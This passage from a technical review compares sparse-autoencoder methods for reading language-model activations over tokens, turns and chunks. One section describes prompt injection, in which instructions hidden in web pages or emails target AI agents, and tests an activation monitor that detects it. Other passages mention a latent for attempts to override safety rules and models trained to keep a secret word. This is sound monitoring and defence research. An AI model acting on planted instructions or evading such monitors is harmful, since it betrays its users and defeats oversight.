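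To test whether the slow states follow a text's subject, Luo and colleagues joined MMLU questions from five subjects and trained classifiers to identify the subject at each token. They scored the classifiers by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As a check, they also averaged the ordinary BatchTopK dictionary's activations over time with the same formula, leaving its encoder unchanged.

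| Codes from Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | AUC with 1% of latents | AUC with all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 25%, or 33% with a refitted decoder | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with a learned λ per latent | 73% | 0.55–0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

(The 1% are the slowest latents where λ is learned, and random ones in the first two rows.)

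In the last column, where all latents are available, a plain moving average of a standard dictionary's codes identified the subject better than the Persistent SAE did. The standard codes therefore already contained the information, spread over many latents and tokens. The Persistent SAE gathers most of it into a small set of latents, without needing subject labels to choose them and without sacrificing reconstruction. Adding a learned memory to an already trained dictionary didn't achieve this, so the encoder has to be trained together with the forgetting rates.

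Even so, subjects remained spread over several latents. For each latent, Luo and colleagues found the eight others that most often fired near it. They then compared the latents' activity in documents that continued the previous document's subject and in documents that changed it. The eight partners were more active if the subject continued, for up to 256 tokens into the new document. The latent itself showed a smaller difference, and matched random latents showed none. A subject may therefore persist more reliably as a group of related latents than as any one of them.

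### Detecting a planted instruction

Luo and colleagues also tested the method on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. They ran Gemma 2 2B as an outside monitor on records of agents built on Llama 3.3 70B. All the attacks in their sample had failed, so the classifier couldn't detect them from a harmful action. They trained the classifier at the end of the untrusted text and tested it up to 350 tokens later.

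Fast latents and standard dictionaries detected the injection best where it ended. Further on, their detection fell towards chance, while the slow states kept a clearer signal. Adding a direction built from the slow latents to the monitor's hidden state also had the largest and most consistent effect on whether it reported an injection.

The dictionary's own memory is probably too short to explain this. At λ = 0.92, almost nothing of a state remains after 350 tokens, and keeping a tenth of it would require a λ of about 0.993. Luo and colleagues think that both new activations and carried-over state contribute. The new activations could come from the model's memory of the injection, or from later text that differs because of it, such as an agent's comment on the instruction it is ignoring. The experiment doesn't test whether the slow latents affect the agent itself.

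### The methods on common ground

Each group evaluated its own method. Bhalla and colleagues and Lubana and colleagues compared theirs mainly with standard dictionaries that they trained themselves. Luo and colleagues retrained both of the other groups' methods, using the same dictionary size, sparsity budget and 500 million training tokens for every method. Their paper is therefore a partial replication by an outside group, although that group was proposing a competing method.

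| Dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, trained by Luo and colleagues | Parameters | Entries the decoder reads per token | Variance explained | Variance explained by the 20 largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 75.5 million | 20 | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Temporal SAE | 75.5 million | 20 | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 1,112 million | 3,678 | 62.3% | 29.4% |
| Persistent SAE | 75.5 million | 560 | 72.5% | 68.9% |

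The Persistent SAE adds only 16,384 parameters, one per latent, while the attention layer of Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion. But the persistent state is far less sparse than the activations that produce it. About 23 latents fire at an average token, while 560 have a state above zero because traces of earlier activations remain, most of them tiny. When only the 20 largest entries are kept, the Persistent SAE explains 2.8 percentage points less than BatchTopK on Gemma and 0.8 points less on Pythia. Luo and colleagues describe this as matching the standard dictionaries, a description that fits the Pythia result better than the Gemma one.

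Temporal Feature Analysis did much worse here than in the results Lubana and colleagues reported, where it equalled BatchTopK. They trained on twice as many tokens, which a layer with a billion parameters may well need. Training this method can also fail, so one poor result under a shared setup doesn't show that it reconstructs badly when well tuned. Reading only 20 entries also goes against its design, because the predictable part was not meant to be sparse.

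For Temporal SAEs, the outside check confirmed the smoothness result on one model and reversed it on the other.

| Smoothness (lower is smoother) | High-level group | Low-level group |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M, Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

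Luo and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it suggests that dividing the latents in advance doesn't guarantee that the slow features end up in the intended group.

They also applied their persistence measure, which separated high-λ from low-λ latents in the Persistent SAE but did not clearly separate the two groups in the Temporal SAE. This could be because the contrastive loss acts on the codes. It rewards similar activations at two adjacent tokens, which a feature lasting for a phrase can provide, and it does not directly constrain the decoder directions that the measure uses.

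The comparison of how well the codes follow a change of subject is less fair, because the slow states were averaged over time and the Temporal SAE's codes were not. Luo and colleagues joined one sentence from each of four subjects and measured how much more similar tokens were within sentences than across them. The gap was 0.57 for the slow states and 0.14 for the Temporal SAE's high-level group. Before averaging, the slow latents' activations had a gap of only 0.03, so averaging produced nearly all of the advantage in this example. A moving average also improved subject detection with an ordinary dictionary, so applying one to the Temporal SAE would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the latents themselves.

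## Dictionaries trained on whole passages

A dictionary that produces one code per passage doesn't need to link the codes of separate tokens. The simplest version averages the hidden states of a passage and learns directions that reconstruct the average. This differs from the pooling described earlier, which combines the codes of a dictionary that has already been trained.

### What an average keeps and loses

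Take the earlier document of 500 tokens, in which five features stay on throughout and each token adds 15 others of its own. Suppose that all have strength 1 and that their directions are roughly at right angles. At a single token, the steady features supply 5/20, or 25%, of the hidden state's squared length. In the average, each steady feature still has strength 1, but each of the 7,500 brief ones has a strength of only 1/500. The squared length is now

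$$5 + \frac{7{,}500}{500^2} = 5.03,$$

and the steady features supply more than 99% of it. A dictionary with a small budget will spend it on them.

A feature active on 5% of the tokens keeps only 5% of its strength in the average, so leaving it out adds 1/400 as much squared error as leaving out an equally strong feature that is active throughout. As with the averaged neurons earlier, a few strong activations can give the same average as many weak ones, and the average doesn't show where in the text they occurred. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) points out that averaging over a text amounts to taking a weighted sum of its sentences. A text that moves from medicine to law therefore has the same average as one that mixes the two throughout at half strength.

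Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, observed both effects with a different tool, a language model trained to describe hidden states in words. They gave it averages over windows of different widths. In models trained to keep a secret word, the descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of the model's turn, so wider windows revealed it less often. In texts where a model had invented a result, descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal this. There, wider windows helped until they extended beyond the invented passage. (The scores on invented results varied a lot between training runs.)

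*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares three ways to summarise a text, which are averaging the activations, using the last token and taking the highest activation. On texts about environmental, social and governance matters, the last token worked best for the environmental task and the highest activation worked best for the social and governance tasks, so averaging is not always the best choice.

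### Turn-averaged SAEs

*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) describes a dictionary of this kind with 256 latents, for averages from GPT-2 Medium. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale. They averaged the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each turn, which is one message from the user or the assistant. Their BatchTopK dictionary has 32,768 latents, and an average of 128 are active per turn. The assistant's turns in their data averaged about 170 tokens, so a standard dictionary with 128 active latents per token would produce over 21,000 activations per turn.

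They also tried two ways of keeping the detail that averaging removes. The decoupled version trains one dictionary on the turn's average, x̄, and another on each token's difference from it, x_t − x̄. The nested version is a single dictionary with an inner group of latents. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \lVert x_t-\hat{x}(x_t)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert \bar{x}-\hat{x}_{\text{inner}}(\bar{x})\rVert_2^2 ,$$

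so all the latents together reconstruct single tokens, while the inner ones must also reconstruct the average by themselves.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 128 | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 128 | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 128 | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 64 + 64 | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The error score is the squared error divided by the average squared length of the vectors, so a dictionary that always returned zero would score 1. The per-token dictionary does badly on averages because they differ from the hidden states it learned from. The turn-averaged dictionary does even worse on single tokens, where it scores above 1.

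That squared length includes any part that all the averages share, so an error of 0.097 doesn't mean that the dictionary explains 90% of the differences between turns. Der and colleagues don't report what error a constant vector would give.

### Judging descriptions of a turn

To find out what the codes captured, Der and colleagues had Claude describe every latent and summarise 2,000 turns under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and intent. A Claude model then judged lists of latent descriptions in two tests. In one, it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the descriptions alone. In the other, it saw two lists and chose the one that covered the summary more completely. As a check without a judge, the researchers also measured the similarity between numerical representations of the descriptions and the summary. For dictionaries that work token by token, they ranked latents by either their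 summed or highest activation over the turn.

| Codes | Right turn out of ten | Comparisons won on completeness | Similarity to the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.663 |
| Per-token, summed | 87.0% | 60.2% | 0.647 |
| Per-token, highest | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.617 |
| Nested, summed | 70.6% | 31.5% | 0.658 |
| Nested, highest | 57.3% | 3.4% | 0.640 |

Rare words make a turn easy to recognise, which explains why the per-token codes succeeded in the first test. The turn-averaged codes gave the most complete descriptions on both other measures, but those measures rank the remaining codes differently. For example, the nested codes come second on similarity but lose most of their comparisons.

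The size of the advantage depends on the judge. When the researchers wrote the opening words of the judge's answer, a common way to fix its format, the share of cases in which it chose turn-averaged codes fell from 83.1% to 49.1%, about chance. A smaller Claude model chose them 82.7% of the time with this technique and 62.7% without it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which summarises the work, asks readers to treat such results as preliminary.

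How Claude described the latents may also favour the turn-averaged dictionary. Claude described the turn-averaged latents from whole turns, but described the per-token latents from turns with the most active tokens marked. This probably led it to describe the per-token latents as responding to words and the turn-averaged latents as responding to subjects and styles, even where two latents responded to the same texts. Writing both sets of descriptions from whole turns would remove this difference.

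In one example, an assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. (The answer is 88.) The turn-averaged code included a latent described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token codes only showed latents for digits and numerical reasoning. The hidden states may reflect the error, or the latent may respond to a kind of puzzle that chatbots usually get wrong, since its strongest examples are other puzzles of this type with wrong answers. Changing the 95 to 88 would show which explanation is right.

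The turn-averaged dictionary also gave sensible results on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average turn in training. For a research paper on drawing grass in real time, the dictionary's latents covered computer graphics, programming and academic writing, while the summed per-token codes missed computer graphics. Der and colleagues chose the two documents they present from about 50, so the examples show that the method can work at this length but not how often it does.

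### Tracing influence between turns

Der and colleagues used the codes to build attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active latent influences latents in later layers and the model's output. A graph of a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes across four layers if each node stands for a latent in a turn, and 128,000 if each node stands for a latent at a token.

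In one test, a prompt contained 12 paragraphs of instructions, and each of eight questions was about one of them. The relevant paragraph's share of the influence was always higher than its share for a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Per-token codes, grouped by turn, gave almost the same increases. Grouping per-token latents also makes the graph just as small, so any advantage of turn-averaged latents here lies in what the nodes mean.

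The meaning did help with a 14-turn conversation in which the model refused, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. The graph led from the nonsense back to a latent for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to earlier turns about nuclear weapons. The graph with per-token codes led instead to chemical names and JSON, a data format. This is one conversation, and the researchers selected the path by hand.

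### Predicting the neighbouring passage

Reconstructing an average still rewards a dictionary for anything that is common in the passage, including its formatting and favourite words. Xu Wang, Yifan Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond Token Scale*, therefore compared reconstruction with predicting the average of a neighbouring passage. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and ran Qwen3.5-9B-Base on each chunk separately, so the hidden states in one chunk contain nothing that the model read in another. If μ_A and μ_B are the averages of two adjacent chunks and x̂ is the dictionary's output, the two basic losses are

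$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mean}}=\lVert \hat{x}(\mu_A)-\mu_A\rVert_2^2,\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cross}}=\tfrac12\Big(\lVert \hat{x}(\mu_A)-\mu_B\rVert_2^2+\lVert \hat{x}(\mu_B)-\mu_A\rVert_2^2\Big).$$

These two versions are called Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk. In a third, Joint-Chunk, all the latents together reconstruct the chunk, and half of them also predict the neighbouring chunk.

A calculation for one feature shows why the choice of target matters. Let v be the variance of the feature's average level across chunks, and r the correlation between its levels in adjacent chunks. Encoding the feature reduces Mean-Chunk's error by v. The best linear prediction of the neighbour's level is r times the chunk's own level, which leaves an error of v(1 − r²), so encoding the feature reduces Cross-Chunk's error by only r²v.

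Averaging alone favours lasting features, through v. With chunks of 128 tokens, the document-level feature from earlier has about 100 times the variance of a scattered feature with the same corpus density. But a long quotation that fills only one chunk has the same value under Mean-Chunk as an equally common feature that continues. Under Cross-Chunk, the quotation has no value if its presence doesn't help to predict the next chunk, while the document-level feature, with r close to 1, keeps nearly all of its value.

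Words that recur also keep some value. For "Noriega", Church's figures for news stories imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two halves of a story. That gives an r² of about 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for "Kennedy" and 0.001 for "except". Predicting the neighbour therefore removes most ordinary words but not the names that a story is about.

An ordinary network with no sparsity limit explained 68% of the variance in a chunk's average from its neighbour's average, and the Joint-Chunk dictionary explained 67%. The model processed the chunks separately, so this can't come from attention between them. The predictable part includes everything that two parts of a document share, from subject to layout.

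### Results for chunk-level dictionaries

Wang and colleagues trained their dictionaries and two token-level ones, a BatchTopK dictionary and a Temporal SAE, on the same billion tokens. Each had 65,536 latents and a budget of 128. They averaged the token-level codes over each chunk.

Cross-Chunk had the highest persistence lift, which compares joint activity in neighbouring chunks with joint activity in unrelated ones. This was expected, since its training rewards latents that help predict the neighbouring chunk. Lift also depends on how common a latent is. The document-level feature from earlier has a lift of about 1%, while a latent that is active throughout half of all documents has a lift of 25%. Average lift therefore reflects both how persistent the latents are and how many documents they occur in.

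In another test, a language model judged each latent by ten passages that strongly activated it. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the passages shared a meaning or function and no rule about words or formatting was enough to explain the pattern. Among 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary, 34.8% were high-level for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for BatchTopK. Random sampling avoids hand-picking latents, but the result still depends on one language model's judgment of what counts as high-level.

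To test retrieval, the researchers ranked 749 chunks by how similar their codes were to the code of a given chunk. Only one of the 749 came from the same document as the given chunk, and it shared few words with it. Cross-Chunk ranked that chunk in the top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the token-level dictionaries. The low word overlap makes this a fair test of whether the codes capture more than wording, but matching two chunks from one document is close to what Cross-Chunk learned to do.

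Wang and colleagues tested the dictionaries on 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields, using field labels that played no part in the training and don't depend on a judge. For each paper, they counted how many of the papers with similar codes belonged to the same field. The share was 70.6% for Cross-Chunk, 67.8% for the Temporal SAE, 66.7% for BatchTopK and 66.6% for Mean-Chunk. Averaging before encoding was therefore no better here than averaging the codes of a standard dictionary, and only predicting the neighbour helped.

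### Recognising a change of plan without the word "wait"

Ma and colleagues found that many latents that appear to track reasoning respond to a few typical words. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on five patterns of reasoning, including backtracking, where a text revises an earlier choice. They selected one latent per pattern from each dictionary, then had a language model write passages that kept the pattern but avoided its usual words. Mean-Chunk's latent detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the token-level dictionaries' latents detected under 5%. An average of hidden states can reflect a change of plan even though it discards their order, because the states after the change can represent what came before it.

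The comparison puts the token-level dictionaries at a disadvantage because the rewritten passages leave out the words that had activated their latents, while no version leaves out whatever Mean-Chunk's latent depends on. A companion set of passages kept the activating words and removed the reasoning. Wang and colleagues average the share of rewritten passages detected and the share of companion passages correctly ignored, so a latent that never fired would score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the Temporal SAE 25.9%, and three of the Joint-Chunk dictionaries between 59% and 64%. Across the five patterns, the chunk-level latents are better than the others but far from reliable detectors of reasoning.

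The results also depend on how token activations are combined. The main test uses a token-level latent's highest activation anywhere in the document. When the researchers first averaged activations within chunks, the share of original backtracking passages that BatchTopK's latent found fell by 31 percentage points, but the share of companion passages it correctly ignored rose by 24 points.

### Codes for what a passage adds

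A passage code can also be designed to leave out persistent features. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns one code to each step of a written solution to a problem. The decoder is a language model that sees the earlier steps and uses the code to rewrite the current one. Because the decoder already has the information in the earlier steps, the sparsity penalty pushes the code to record only what is new. When Yang and colleagues decoded a step's code after a different set of earlier steps, three language-model judges found almost none of the original background in the result. Such a code is useful for studying decisions within a text, but a document-level feature should appear in it only at the step that introduces the feature.

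### Where a feature starts and stops

A single code for a whole passage can't show where a feature begins or ends. A researcher could move a window along the text and encode the average at each position, but this blurs the boundary. If a text switches to French, the French signal in a 128-token average reaches half strength only after 64 tokens.

Shorter windows preserve more detail from single tokens. In the example with five steady features and 15 brief ones per token, the steady features supply about 98% of the average's squared length over 128 tokens and 91% over 32. If real texts are similar, windows of a few dozen tokens would be long enough to bring out steady features. The nested and decoupled dictionaries also produce a code at each token, so they don't need a short window to represent single words. But the decoupled version uses one turn-level code for the whole turn, so it can't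 locate a change of subject within it.

### Features of an average and features of the model

A latent learned from averages need not match anything at a single token. Suppose ten words about astronomy each have their own feature, each feature is active on 3% of the tokens in astronomy texts, and no two are active together. Each then has an average strength of 0.03. Because the ten features are common in the same texts, a dictionary can replace them with one latent pointing equally towards all of them, with an activation of 0.03 × √10, or about 0.095. A reader would label it "astronomy", but 70% of the tokens have no component in that direction, and the other 30% have one only because of a particular word.

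The nested dictionary provides some evidence that not all the latents are of this kind. Its inner latents have to reconstruct averages, but they are also used to encode single tokens. About 99% of the 128 strongest latents in a turn were inner ones, and the error on single tokens rose only from 0.162 to 0.167, so the directions that account for averages are also useful at single tokens. These results don't show whether an inner latent is active at most of a turn's tokens or only a few.

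Der and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by adding a latent's direction to the hidden states at every token of a turn and measuring the change in the input to another latent in a later layer. The change almost always had the predicted sign. Its size also correlated with the predicted size, though less strongly for turn-averaged latents than for the other two kinds. These results support the graphs' estimates of what happens when the hidden states shift in a given direction. But such estimates could also be accurate for an arbitrary direction, so their accuracy doesn't show that the model itself uses the turn-averaged latents as units.

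Steering has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues added one latent's direction at every token and had a language model judge whether the output moved towards the latent's description. Mean-Chunk scored highest, but they tried at least five strengths for each latent and kept the best score, which favours lucky outcomes. They also report no comparison with random directions. Even a clear success would show only that the model responds to the direction when it is added at every token, which is an unusual input for a feature made up of scattered words.

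Removing a direction would be more informative than adding it. In the astronomy example, a researcher could remove the latent's direction only at tokens where none of the ten words is active. If the model's predictions got worse there, the direction would carry information about the subject between the words, as a document-level feature should. If the predictions stayed the same, the latent would describe the passage's vocabulary rather than information the model carries from token to token.
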